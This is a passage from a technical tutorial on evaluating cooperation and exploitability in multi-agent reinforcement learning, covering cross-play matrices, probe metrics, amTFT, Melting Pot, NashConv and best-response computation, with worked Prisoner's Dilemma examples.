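With several training runs, the evaluator can arrange all possible pairings in a table and measure how much is lost when partners change. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call this a joint-policy correlation matrix. They repeat the same training several times with only the random seed changed. Each row belongs to the first player's policy from one run and each column to the second player's policy from one run. The entry is the sum of the two players' average returns. Entries on the diagonal pair policies that trained together, and all others pair strangers. For games with non-negative rewards, the average proportional loss is

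$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}$$

where D̄ is the mean of the diagonal entries and Ō the mean of the others.

Suppose one training run in the standing game produces two copies of win-stay lose-shift, and another produces tit-for-tat for the first player and always-cooperate for the second. The entries below are averaged over start states.

| First player's policy | Second player: win-stay lose-shift (run 1) | Second player: always-cooperate (run 2) |
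|---|---|---|
| Win-stay lose-shift (run 1) | 58.3 + 58.3 = 116.6 | 78.25 + 30.75 = 109 |
| Tit-for-tat (run 2) | 45 + 45 = 90 | 60.2 + 57.8 = 118 |

The diagonal averages 117.3 and the other two entries average 99.5, a loss of about 15%. The two mismatches have different causes. Tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift fail to coordinate, so both score lower. Win-stay lose-shift exploits always-cooperate whenever play starts from CD or DC, but this lowers the pair's combined payoff much less, so the exploitation is barely visible in the sum.

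The percentage also depends on the baseline. Permanent mutual defection would give the pair 42.5, and the loss is about 24% of what the training partners gain over that level.

Lanctot and colleagues computed the loss for agents that learned independently, each treating the other as part of the environment. In Laser Tag, where an agent earns a point by hitting the other twice with a beam, the loss was 34.2% on the smallest map and 71.7% on the largest, where the agents saw less of their surroundings at any time. The loss was 0.3% in an apple-collecting game without tagging and 2.2% in a game where both agents had to reach their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues attribute these small losses to how little coordination the two games require.

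The Laser Tag figures show strong dependence on familiar partners, but they don't measure cooperation. The return there counts hits, so partners with a high total have learned to find and tag each other. A low loss doesn't prove cooperation either, because if every training run produced always-defect, all the entries would be equal and the loss would be zero. The percentage loss therefore has to be reported together with the size of the entries.

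When Lanctot and colleagues trained agents to respond to mixtures of other learned policies, the agents depended less on their training partners, and the loss from pairing them with strangers fell to 5.5% and 15% on the two maps. On the smallest map, training partners earned slightly less together than before (28.2 instead of 30.4), but strangers earned much more (26.6 instead of 20).

### Probing with a cooperator and a defector

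Strangers from other training runs are a sample of what one training method produces. They may include no determined cheat and no unconditional cooperator. Probe opponents fill this gap, because the evaluator chooses their behavior. Lerer and Peysakhovich use two of them, a cooperator C and a defector D, and derive three metrics. Write S₁(X, Y) for the average reward of a policy X when it plays Y, and S₂(X, Y) for the reward of Y in the same match:

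$$\text{SelfMatch}(X)=S_1(X,X)$$

$$\text{Safety}(X)=S_1(X,D)-S_1(D,D)$$

$$\text{IncentC}(X)=S_2(X,C)-S_2(X,D)$$

SelfMatch is the reward the policy earns when paired with a copy of itself. Safety is the policy's reward against a defector minus what another defector would have earned in its place, so a strongly negative value means that the defector greatly harms the policy. IncentC is the partner's gain from cooperating with the policy instead of defecting, so a negative value means that the partner earns more by defecting.

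In the standing game, always-cooperate and always-defect can serve as the probes. The values in the table are averages over all start states, except in the two columns for play that starts from CC.

| Policy | SelfMatch from CC | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC from CC | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 60 | 59.25 | −19 | −38 | −38 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 60 | 58.3 | −9.5 | −0.97 | −28.5 |
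| Tit-for-tat | 60 | 45 | −0.48 | 34.2 | 34.7 |
| Grim | 60 | 30.75 | −0.24 | 34.2 | −5.7 |
| Always defect | 22 | 21.25 | 0 | −19 | −19 |

Only tit-for-tat rewards cooperation both when play starts from CC and when averaged over start states. Grim rewards it equally well from CC, but the average incentive it gives a partner to cooperate is negative, because after any earlier defection the partner gains nothing by cooperating.

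### Tit-for-tat in games without a "cooperate" button

Lerer and Peysakhovich designed their metrics to test approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), a policy that extends tit-for-tat to games where cooperation takes a long sequence of actions. They first train two policies in self-play. Agents that maximize the sum of both players' rewards learn the cooperative policy, and agents that each maximize their own reward learn the policy used as punishment.

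During a match, amTFT starts with the cooperative policy and estimates at each step how much its partner has gained by departing from cooperation:

$$d_t = Q_2(s_t,a_t)-Q_2\!\left(s_t,\pi_2^C(s_t)\right)$$

Q₂(s, a) is the partner's expected reward if it takes action a now and both players cooperate afterwards. The first term uses the action the partner took, and the second uses the action the cooperative policy would have taken. In the experiments, amTFT estimated the difference by simulating the rest of the game many times with each action. It adds up these gains, and when the total passes a threshold, it switches to the punishment policy for k steps and then returns to cooperation. It sets k so that the partner loses more than α times the gain, where α > 1.

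In the standing game, a single defection against a cooperator gains 2. With α = 1.5, the punishment must reduce the partner's payoff by more than 3. One round of mutual defection reduces it by 2, and two rounds reduce it by 2 + 0.95 × 2 = 3.9, so k is 2. A permanent defector would then earn 5, 1 and 1 in every three rounds, an average of about 2.33, compared with 3 from cooperating. The defector still exploits amTFT each time amTFT returns to cooperation, so amTFT averages about 0.67.

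Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in the Coin Game described earlier, which they call Coins, and in a version of Pong where scoring a point gives the scorer a reward of 1 and the other player −2. The players' combined reward is therefore highest when neither scores. They trained each kind of policy 100 times for Coins and 18 times for Pong, and averaged 1,000 matches for each pairing. Their version of Grim switches permanently to the selfish policy as soon as its partner's action differs from the predicted one.

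| Policy | Coins: SelfMatch | Coins: Safety | Coins: IncentC | Pong: SelfMatch | Pong: Safety | Pong: IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 | −1 | −18 | −14 |
| Selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 | −7 | 0 | −19 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 | −2 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 | −7 | 0 | −18 |

In Coins, amTFT paired with a copy of itself scores close to what two cooperative policies score together, and it is the only policy whose partner does better by cooperating than by defecting. The defector still lowers amTFT's score, but far less than it lowers the cooperative policy's. Grim behaves almost exactly like the selfish policy because it treats any unexpected step as a defection, and two cooperative players can take different but equally good routes to a coin. amTFT bases punishment on what the partner gained, so a harmless detour should not trigger it.

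The Pong results are less certain. The paper's appendix lists the average reward for every pairing. These averages reproduce all the reported scores for Coins, but for Pong they give amTFT a Safety of −4 instead of −1 and an IncentC of 0 instead of 2.5, differences too large to be rounding errors. According to the appendix averages, a partner does equally well whether it cooperates with amTFT or defects against it.

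### What one fixed defector cannot reveal

A policy can be safe against a permanent defector, which is easy to recognise, and still be exploitable by a subtler opponent. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row. Starting from a history of mutual cooperation, it earns a SelfMatch of 60 in the standing game. It cooperates with a permanent defector for two rounds and then defects, so its Safety is about −1.85 and its IncentC about 30.6. By these three metrics it is almost as good as tit-for-tat.

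However, a partner that defects every other round never triggers the retaliation. Its payoffs alternate between 5 and 3, worth about 79.5 in all, compared with 60 for steady cooperation. Tit-for-two-tats gets about 30.8. This opponent isn't one of the probes, so it doesn't affect any of the three metrics.

In Coins, the defector D is itself trained, so every Safety score depends on how well D has learned to grab coins. A clumsy defector would make all policies look safe. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore also trained a new selfish agent against each fixed policy, which is a step towards finding a best response.

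Later methods have made a learning partner the main test. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained selfish agents alongside "imitators", which receive an extra reward for being as helpful or harmful to others as the selfish agent is. The selfish agents learned to behave better because the imitators soon repeated any antisocial behavior. When training continued without imitators, the selfish agents went back to free-riding. A score from the joint training alone would not have shown that their better behavior depended on the imitators.

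Eccles and colleagues also used Coins and concluded that their method fell short of amTFT's near-perfect cooperation. They gave no numerical comparison because they had rebuilt the game. In their version, two perfect cooperators could expect about 50 points between them, whereas amTFT averaged 63 points per player in the original. Scores from different versions of a game can be compared only after rescaling.

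A more recent method removes one of amTFT's requirements, access to the partner's rewards during training. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, have the agent learn to predict its partner's reply to each of its own actions. It then values an action by adding its estimated return to the return it would expect if the two players swapped places:

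$$Q^{C}(s,a_1,a_2)=Q(s,a_1,a_2)+\alpha\,Q(s,\hat a_2,a_1)$$

Here â₂ is the predicted reply, and α now sets the weight of the partner's perspective. Replacing the plus sign with a minus gives a second, hostile policy. Their Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as before, except that the temptation is 4. Take α = 1 and consider one round. If the partner will cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting is worth 4 + 0 = 4. If the partner will defect, cooperating is worth 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting is worth 1 + 1 = 2. The agent therefore cooperates in both cases, so it works very well with a copy of itself, but any other partner can easily exploit it.

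The experiments support this. In self-play, the cooperative version reached the highest possible total reward. Paired with a selfish agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it earned 0.7 and its partner earned 3.7. Morri and colleagues then let the agent switch to its hostile policy for a fixed number of steps whenever its partner's actions fell too far short of those expected from a cooperator. The total reward with the PPO agent rose to 5.99 out of a possible 6, whereas two PPO agents paired together reached only 2. Only mutual cooperation gives a total of 6 in this game, so a total this close to 6 rules out an unequal split.

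Switching helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player relative of Cleanup. Two PPO agents reached a total reward of 14, compared with 16 for a PPO agent paired with the switching version and 18 for one paired with the purely cooperative version. Each figure comes from only five runs, and the ranges overlap. The switching agent also tried to disable its partner with a beam about twice as often as the cooperative one did, and a disabled partner cannot clean the river. A method that prevents exploitation can thus hinder cooperation when the main difficulty is dividing up the work.

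A PPO partner is a more demanding probe than a fixed defector because it searches for behavior that increases its own reward. It may still miss a rewarding form of cheating that another learner would find. Morri and colleagues did not report Safety or IncentC, so their agent can't be compared with amTFT in the table above.

### Held-out populations

With more than two players, the partners form a population, and the evaluator can hide part of it during training. Melting Pot is a set of test games built on this idea. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes each test scenario as a "substrate" (the physical game, with its map and rules) combined with a background population of agents that the tested agents have never met. The tested agents, called the focal population, may practise on the substrate beforehand, so any drop in their performance should come from the unfamiliar partners. In resident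 mode, the focal agents are the majority and have to cope with a few newcomers. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to fit in with the others' habits.

The main score is the average return per focal agent. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) justifies this choice by the need for one clear number for comparing algorithms. It suggests also measuring the background population's return, to see whether the focal agents harm others, and the inequality within that population.

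The secondary measures matter because a high focal score can come from exploitation. When win-stay lose-shift visits a population of unconditional cooperators in the standing game, it averages 78.25 and its hosts average 30.75. Mutual cooperation would have earned it 59.25. On focal score alone, it would therefore rank above a policy that cooperated with the hosts.

A public contest gives some evidence of how such a test works when people compete to do well on it. Twenty-three teams entered agents, and the organisers evaluated the final submissions on 51 held-out scenarios. They rescaled the scores so that 0 matched the worst baseline agent and 1 the best. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later reanalysed the results to find out which abilities explained them. They labelled each scenario with the kinds of cooperation it required and fitted a statistical model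 in which an agent is more likely to succeed the further its abilities exceed those requirements.

Entries with stronger cooperative abilities did not consistently score higher, and some low-scoring entries were better at particular kinds of cooperation than entries ranked above them. The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that required no cooperation. According to the organisers, the winner had used a hand-written policy tailored to particular substrates. Tešić and colleagues suspect that some teams, intentionally or not, gained their advantage in scenarios where cooperation mattered little.

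Their estimates depend on the labels, which they consider incomplete and partly redundant, so the ability profile of any single entry is uncertain. A clearer weakness of the contest is that teams knew the substrates and could prepare for them, although hidden partners kept them from preparing for particular opponents. If an agent can earn a high return in a scenario while ignoring its neighbours, replacing those neighbours tests very little. Lanctot's apple collectors similarly lost only 0.3% of their reward when their partners changed.

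## Decide what counts as being exploited

Testing a policy against strangers and probes covers only the opponents that the evaluator included, but how exploitable the policy is depends on every opponent it could meet and on what those opponents want. An opponent that wants the highest payoff for itself cooperates with tit-for-tat, and both average 3 per round. An opponent that wants to hurt tit-for-tat defects in every round and holds it to 1. Researchers have used "exploitability" for several quantities, and tit-for-tat is exploitable under only some of them.

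### Three quantities that share a name

The policy under study, π₁, earns u₁(π₁, π₂) against an opponent's policy π₂, and the opponent earns u₂(π₁, π₂). Both payoffs can be discounted values or long-run averages.

A player's deviation gain, which game theorists also call regret, is the most it could add to its payoff by changing its own policy while the other player's policy stays the same. The sum of the players' deviation gains is NashConv:

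$$\delta_2=\max_{\pi'}u_2(\pi_1,\pi')-u_2(\pi_1,\pi_2),\qquad \text{NashConv}(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\delta_1+\delta_2$$

Player 1's gain δ₁ has the same form with the roles swapped. Lanctot and colleagues used NashConv to evaluate poker agents. They interpret it as a distance from Nash equilibrium because it is zero exactly when neither player can gain by deviating.

The best-response payoff is what π₁ earns when the opponent does as well as possible for itself:

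$$u_1(\pi_1,b)\quad\text{where}\quad b\in\arg\max_{\pi'}u_2(\pi_1,\pi')$$

The security value is what π₁ earns against the opponent that harms it most:

$$\min_{\pi'}u_1(\pi_1,\pi')$$

A player's security level is the highest security value that any policy can reach. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that a player can work out this level from its own payoffs alone. In the standing Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1 per round, the same floor as in the folk theorem.

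The table gives long-run payoffs per round when play starts from mutual cooperation. The opponent's gain is relative to the payoff when two copies of the policy play each other.

| Policy | Opponent's deviation gain | Best-response payoff | Security value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0 | 0.5 to 3 | 0.5 |

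Only the best-response payoff separates tit-for-tat from always-defect. Win-stay lose-shift has a range in that column because its opponent averages 3 by either always cooperating or always defecting, while win-stay lose-shift gets 3 if the opponent cooperates and 0.5 if it defects.

The deviation gain also depends on the current partner. When always-cooperate plays a permanent defector, the opponent's deviation gain falls from 2 to 0 because it already earns the maximum of 5, even though it is fully exploiting the cooperator. NashConv for this pair is 1, entirely because the cooperator would earn 1 instead of 0 by defecting.

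### Why the quantities agree in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, u₂ = −u₁, so an opponent that maximizes its own payoff also minimizes the other player's. The best-response payoff and the security value are therefore equal, and the other player gets the same payoff whichever best response the opponent picks.

NashConv is closely related to them. The players' current payoffs add up to zero and drop out, which leaves

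$$\text{NashConv}=\Big[v^*-\min_{\pi'}u_1(\pi_1,\pi')\Big]+\Big[\max_{\pi'}u_1(\pi',\pi_2)-v^*\Big]$$

Here v* is the value of the game, the payoff that player 1 can guarantee itself and player 2 can hold it to. Each bracket is the amount by which one player's policy falls short of the game value against its worst opponent. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) derives NashConv from these shortfalls, and *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) rewrites exploitability as the same sum.

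In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. If player 1 always plays rock and player 2 always plays scissors, player 1 can't improve and player 2 can gain 2 by switching to paper, so NashConv is 2. Each policy scores −1 against its worst opponent, which is 1 below the game value of 0. These two shortfalls also add up to 2, even though the players' individual gains are 0 and 2 and their shortfalls are both 1.

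Published exploitability figures also differ in scale. Lanctot and colleagues treat exploitability in two-player games as NashConv, while *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) and Timbers and colleagues divide NashConv by the number of players. Timbers and colleagues list a NashConv of 1.56 for random play in Liar's Dice, so its exploitability is 0.78 by their definition and 1.56 by Lanctot and colleagues' definition. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) also uses the per-player average and states it explicitly for two-player zero-sum games.

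The argument fails in general-sum games because harming an opponent doesn't always benefit the player who does it. Defecting against tit-for-tat lowers the defector's long-run payoff by 2 per round, so the worst opponent for tit-for-tat isn't a best response to it.

General-sum games also have no single game value to fall short of. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents an algorithm for games such as chess and poker, notes that equilibrium policies in two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable, meaning that if each player takes its policy from a different equilibrium, the result is still an equilibrium. The paper calls the guarantees of Nash equilibrium "less meaningful" outside this setting. In the game of two concertgoers described earlier, going to Bach together and going to Stravinsky together both have a NashConv of zero, but if each player follows a different one of these equilibria,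 both get nothing. By choosing at random in the right proportions, they could have guaranteed themselves about 1.33 and 0.67 on average.

### Cooperative robustness

Luo and colleagues base their measure on the best-response payoff and report the opponent's payoff next to it. They call the pair cooperative robustness (CR):

$$\text{CR}(\pi_1,\pi_b)=\left(\bar V^{\pi_1|\pi_b},\ \bar V^{\pi_b|\pi_1}\right),\qquad \pi_b=\arg\min_{\pi\in \text{BR}(\pi_1)}\bar V^{\pi_1|\pi}$$

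BR(π₁) is the set of policies that earn the most possible against π₁ from every start state. The bars again denote averages over start states. If several policies qualify, π_b is the one against which π₁ earns the least.

In the standing game with a discount factor of 0.95, always-cooperate is the only best response to tit-for-tat from every start state. The CR of tit-for-tat is therefore (60.2, 57.8), the same as its paired cooperativeness with always-cooperate. The tie rule doesn't affect this result or the one for win-stay lose-shift, where discounting breaks the opponent's tie between cooperating and defecting. Under long-run average payoffs, the tie remains, and the rule lowers win-stay lose-shift's payoff from 3 to 0.5.

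### Should ties count against the policy?

Economists have debated the same question for Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower replies after seeing it. A policy that its owner fixes before deployment is such a commitment. The usual convention, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that an indifferent follower does what is best for the leader, while the weak version assumes it does what is worst for the leader.

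Hargreaves Heap and Seven discuss a one-round game in which this assumption makes a large difference. John Harsanyi analysed the game in 1964. Player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 picks x | Player 2 picks y |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks x | 3 and 1 | 0 and 2 |
| Player 1 picks y | 1 and 4 | 2 and 0 |

Suppose player 1 commits to picking x with probability 4/5. Player 2 then expects 1.6 from either action, but player 1 expects 2.6 if player 2 picks x and only 0.4 if player 2 picks y. This commitment is also player 1's strategy in the game's only Nash equilibrium, where player 2 picks each action with probability 1/2 and player 1 averages 1.5. The equilibrium therefore has a NashConv of zero, although player 2 could reduce player 1's expected payoff to 0.4 by always picking y, without lowering its own.

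Such ties are to be expected when the leader's best commitment is a random mixture. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that, for almost all payoffs, the best commitment under favourable tie-breaking is either a single action, with no harmful tie, or a random mixture to which the follower has another best response that hurts the leader. In Harsanyi's game, player 1 earns more by picking x more often, as long as player 2 picks x. Player 2 switches to y once player 1's probability of picking x exceeds 4/5, so player 1's best commitment is exactly 4/5, where player 2 is indifferent. The theorem covers one-round games with finitely many actions. It gives some reason to expect ties in learned policies too, if training has optimized them against opponents that respond well, but it doesn't prove that they occur.

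The main argument for favourable tie-breaking is that the leader can usually induce it. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) justifies the convention this way, citing earlier work by Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir. If player 1 lowers the probability of x from 0.80 to 0.79, player 2 strictly prefers x (1.63 against 1.58), and player 1 earns 2.58. Counting the tie against player 1 gives the 0.80 commitment a value of only 0.4, even though the two commitments are almost identical.

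This is a good reply for a designer, who can still adjust the policy, but an evaluator has to grade the policy as it is. Even a designer may be unable to make the adjustment. Bulinski and colleagues cite security games in which constraints on how a defender can deploy its resources rule it out. The adjustment also protects only against opponents that never give up any of their own payoff. At 0.79, player 2 can still pick y, giving up 0.05 and leaving player 1 with 0.42.

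Another argument is that a follower will do the leader a favour when its own payoff is unaffected. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) considers this reasonable to expect of a single follower. With several followers, the equilibrium that is best for the leader may be worse for all of them than another one, so the paper has the leader plan for the equilibrium that is worst for the leader instead. But there is no particular reason to expect even a single learned opponent to break ties in the leader's favour. If its reward contains only its own payoff, its choice between tied actions may depend on the random seed or on the order in which the program lists the actions.

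*Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) formalizes the pessimistic, worst-case rule for games with many states and finds that it makes the leader's problem computationally harder than the optimistic rule does. The difficulty is in searching for the best commitment, which an evaluator given a fixed policy doesn't have to do.

Counting ties against the policy is the better default for an evaluator, because a real opponent may not break them in the policy's favour. However, this rule assumes an odd opponent, one that will do any amount of harm if its own payoff stays the same, but none if its payoff would fall even slightly. If the two ways of breaking ties give very different results, the evaluator should report both.

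### Which quantity suits which purpose

NashConv is the right quantity for checking whether a pair of policies is in equilibrium, for example whether either of two trained sellers could gain by changing only its own policy. A low NashConv doesn't mean that the outcome is good, since two permanent defectors have a NashConv of zero. When NashConv is above zero, its size also depends on the units of each player's payoffs, as any sum across players does.

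If the opponents will be self-interested, cooperative robustness is more informative than the security value, which would be too pessimistic. A rival firm that undercuts a pricing policy does so for profit, so we should measure what the policy earns when the rival maximizes profit. Lerer and Peysakhovich's amTFT, which extends tit-for-tat to longer games, is an example. Its Safety score in Coins was −16, so a defector could harm it. But when they trained a new selfish agent against amTFT, the agent earned more by cooperating than by defecting, so it learned to cooperate, and both players earned more than selfish agents earn together.

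If a policy will face hostile opponents, such as a competitor willing to lose money to drive a firm out of the market, the evaluator needs its security value. Testing against one chosen defector can overestimate this value but never underestimate it, because some other opponent might do more harm. Consider a policy that defects after mutual defection and cooperates otherwise. Starting from mutual defection, it earns 1 per round against a permanent defector. Against an opponent that cooperates once and then defects forever, it earns 5 in the first round and 0 in every later round.

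A policy can have a high security value and still cooperate. Tit-for-tat has the same long-run security value as always-defect and still earns 3 with a partner who cooperates. Hargreaves Heap and Seven also construct one-round games in which cautious players do better. In one of them, two players who each maximize their guaranteed payoff earn 6.125 each, while two players who follow the game's only Nash equilibrium earn 5.75. The cautious strategy guarantees 5.5, and the equilibrium strategy guarantees only 2.5. They show that such an advantage over every equilibrium is impossible when both players have just two actions. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the cautious choice is to defect.

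### Opponents that do not best-respond

A spiteful opponent falls between a self-interested one and a purely hostile one, because it cares about its own payoff but also about being ahead. Hargreaves Heap and Seven note that if both players care only about the difference between their payoffs, any two-player game becomes zero-sum. An opponent that cares only about this difference defects against tit-for-tat forever, because it then finishes slightly ahead, although both players earn far less than they would by cooperating.

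A mildly spiteful opponent, which maximizes its own payoff minus λ times tit-for-tat's payoff, still does best by cooperating when λ is below about 0.77. The same calculation shows that any opponent can lower tit-for-tat's payoff by at most about 1.3 units for each unit of its own payoff that it gives up, compared with steady cooperation.

Win-stay lose-shift has no such protection. If the temptation payoff were 4.8 instead of 5, the best response to it would be to cooperate, and win-stay lose-shift would earn 60 from a cooperative start. An opponent that defected anyway would lose only 0.97 and reduce win-stay lose-shift's payoff to 12.26. A measure that assumes an exact best response would therefore rate the policy as robust at 4.8 and badly exploited at 5.

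This matters because real opponents make errors. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) allows for errors, which can come from limited rationality or limited observation, by letting the follower choose any response within a margin δ of the best one. An evaluator can do the same by reporting the policy's lowest payoff across all such responses. With a margin of 1, win-stay lose-shift gets at most 12.26 at either temptation payoff, while tit-for-tat gets at least 58.7.

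A margin doesn't cover accidents, which can greatly reduce the payoff of the player that makes them. An opponent that defects once by mistake against Grim loses 34.20 even if it plays as well as possible afterwards, which is far more than a margin of 1. Yet the mistake also reduces Grim's payoff from 60 to 21.05.

The best response also depends on how much the opponent values future payoffs. Steady cooperation is a best response to tit-for-tat only if the opponent's discount factor is at least 2/3. A less patient opponent gains by defecting in some rounds. If the opponent's patience is unknown, the evaluator can repeat the calculation with several discount factors for the opponent while keeping the policy's discount factor fixed.

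Some learning algorithms also use external regret, which ignores how other players would react. It compares a player's total payoff with what its best single action would have earned against the moves the other player actually made. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) points out that in a repeated game, an early deviation can change what the other players do long afterwards. A player that has always cooperated with tit-for-tat has an external regret of 2 per round, because defecting against the same cooperative moves would have earned 5 each time. Its deviation gain is 0, because tit-for-tat would have retaliated. An opponent trained to reduce external regret may therefore defect where a best responder would cooperate.

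All three quantities also assume that the policy stays fixed and faces a single opponent. If the policy keeps learning, an opponent may accept losses now to influence what the policy learns. If there are several opponents, they may achieve together what none of them could alone.

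## Compute or approximate the best response

To find a best response, the evaluator first freezes the policy under study, so the other player (the responder) faces a single-agent decision problem with fixed rules. For example, win-stay lose-shift always cooperates after mutual cooperation, so the responder knows that cooperating again leads to another round of mutual cooperation and that defecting earns 5. If both players could still change their policies, each player's best choice would depend on what the other learned, and no single calculation could find it.

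A single-agent problem with discounted payoffs and finitely many states has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every state. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, only 16 deterministic policies depend only on the previous round, so the evaluator could try them all. The pricing game with 15 prices and 225 states has more than 10²⁶⁴ such policies, so the evaluator needs a better method.

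### Value iteration

Luo and colleagues obtain best responses by value iteration, which improves an estimate of each state's value until the estimates stop changing. States in this section are written with the responder's action first. One sweep updates every state by the rule

$$V_{k+1}(s)=r_b(s)+\gamma\max_{a}\sum_{a'}\pi(s,a')\,V_k(a,a')$$

Here r_b(s) is the responder's payoff in state s, a is its next action, and π(s, a′) is the probability that the frozen policy picks a′. The procedure is as follows:

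1. Set the value of every state to zero.
2. For each state and each action, average the values of the possible next states, using the frozen policy's probabilities as weights.
3. Keep the higher average, discount it once and add the payoff of the current state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values barely change, then have the responder take the action with the higher average in each state.

Against win-stay lose-shift, the first sweeps give these values.

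| Sweep | CC | CD | DC | DD | Better action after CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | either |
| 2 | 7.75 | 0.95 | 5.95 | 5.75 | defect |
| 3 | 10.36 | 5.46 | 10.46 | 8.36 | cooperate |
| 4 | 12.94 | 7.94 | 12.94 | 10.94 | defect |
| 5 | 15.30 | 10.39 | 15.39 | 13.30 | defect |
| Limit | 60.97 | 56.03 | 61.03 | 58.97 | defect |

After k sweeps, a state's value is the most the responder could earn if play stopped after k payoffs, counting the start state's payoff. With one round left after CC, the responder should defect. With two rounds left, it should cooperate and then defect. From the fourth sweep on, defecting after CC is better than cooperating.

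If no value changed by more than ε in the last sweep, every value is within εγ/(1 − γ) of its limit, or 19ε at a discount factor γ of 0.95. Stopping when the values change by 0.01 per sweep therefore leaves a possible error of 0.19. A responder that cooperates once more after CC before it starts to defect loses only about 0.05, so an error of that size could in principle produce the wrong reply.

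Value iteration returns one best response, but cooperative robustness requires the best response that gives the frozen policy the lowest payoff. To find it, the evaluator can list all actions in each state that tie for the best value, allowing a small tolerance for rounding. The evaluator then runs value iteration again with only those actions, minimizing the frozen policy's payoff.

### What the responder has to remember

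The calculation works only if the state contains everything that affects the policy's next move. If the policy depends only on the last round, the state can be that round's actions. A policy that depends on the last n rounds needs 4ⁿ states in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is 16 for two rounds and about a million for ten. In a pricing game where two firms each choose among 15 prices, two rounds need 50,625 states.

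Some policies also keep a counter or other internal memory. In the standing game, amTFT punishes a defection with two rounds of defection and then cooperates again. After one round of mutual defection, a responder that sees only the last round can't tell whether amTFT will defect or cooperate next. It may cooperate too early and earn 0 instead of 1, or defect too late and set off another punishment. To prove that cooperation is the best reply to amTFT, Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore augment the game's state with the number of punishment rounds left.

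In the tested version of amTFT, a responder must also track the policy's running total of its partner's gains to find out how much it can take before amTFT punishes it. It can work out both numbers from the history of play if it knows the policy's rules. But it can only estimate private information, such as the policy's hidden cards, from the policy's behavior, so an evaluator who reveals that information to the responder will overstate what a real opponent could achieve.

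Many learned policies are recurrent neural networks, whose internal memory summarises everything they have observed. The evaluator can't list the states of this memory in a table. But the responder can use its own recurrent network, or it can simulate the policy's next actions using a copy of the policy and its memory.

### Win-stay lose-shift: a gain of 1 and a loss of 46.5

The limits in the table are for a responder that always defects. From CC, this responder earns about 61.0, compared with 60 for continued cooperation.

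The responder's four values average 59.25. The policy's values against it, for the same four states, are 12.26, 14.74, 9.74 and 10.26, which average 11.75. The cooperative robustness of win-stay lose-shift is therefore (11.75, 59.25). When two copies of the policy play each other, each averages 58.3, so the responder gains 0.95 by exploiting the policy, and the policy loses 46.55.

If the temptation payoff drops from 5 to 4 and everything else stays the same, permanent defection is worth only about 51.2 starting from CC. The best response is then to cooperate after CC and DD and defect after CD and DC, which is identical to win-stay lose-shift. Mutual cooperation resumes, and the pair becomes (58.05, 58.05).

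The point where the verdict changes follows from comparing two rounds. Suppose the last round was CC. A responder that defects twice earns T and then P, because win-stay lose-shift cooperates in the first of these rounds and defects in the second. A responder that cooperates twice earns R both times. The policy then cooperates next in either case, since it treats DD and CC alike, so the rest of the game is worth the same. Defecting is better exactly when

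$$T+0.95P>1.95R$$

With P = 1 and R = 3, this means that T must be greater than 4.9.

| Temptation payoff T | Best response | Policy's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Win-stay lose-shift | 58.05 | 58.05 |
| 4.89 | Win-stay lose-shift | 58.27 | 58.27 |
| 4.91 | Always defect | 11.73 | 58.37 |
| 5 | Always defect | 11.75 | 59.25 |

Between 4.89 and 4.91, the responder's average rises by 0.10 and the policy's average falls by 46.5. The responder's best achievable value changes smoothly with the payoffs, but the behavior that achieves it can change abruptly, and the policy's payoff depends on that behavior.

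Luo and colleagues use win-stay lose-shift as an example of a policy that cooperates well with its training partner but that a permanent defector can exploit. This holds with the standing payoffs, but not in Morri and colleagues' version of the game, where the temptation payoff T is 4, if the opponent's discount factor is 0.95. Even in that version, a less patient opponent can still gain by defecting. An opponent with discount factor γ does better by always defecting than by cooperating when T + γP > (1 + γ)R. At T = 4.8 this is true for γ below 0.9, and at T = 5 it is true for any γ below 1.

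An evaluator rarely knows real payoffs to within 0.4%, the size of the step from 4.89 to 4.91. In a pricing game, payoffs come from an estimated demand formula. It is therefore worth repeating the calculation with slightly different payoffs and reporting any change in the conclusion, especially when each calculation takes a fraction of a second.

### Best responses by search

Exact best responses become impossible to compute in large games. Researchers have computed them for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes and about 10¹⁴ decision points. The no-limit version has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, which is far too many for an exact calculation.

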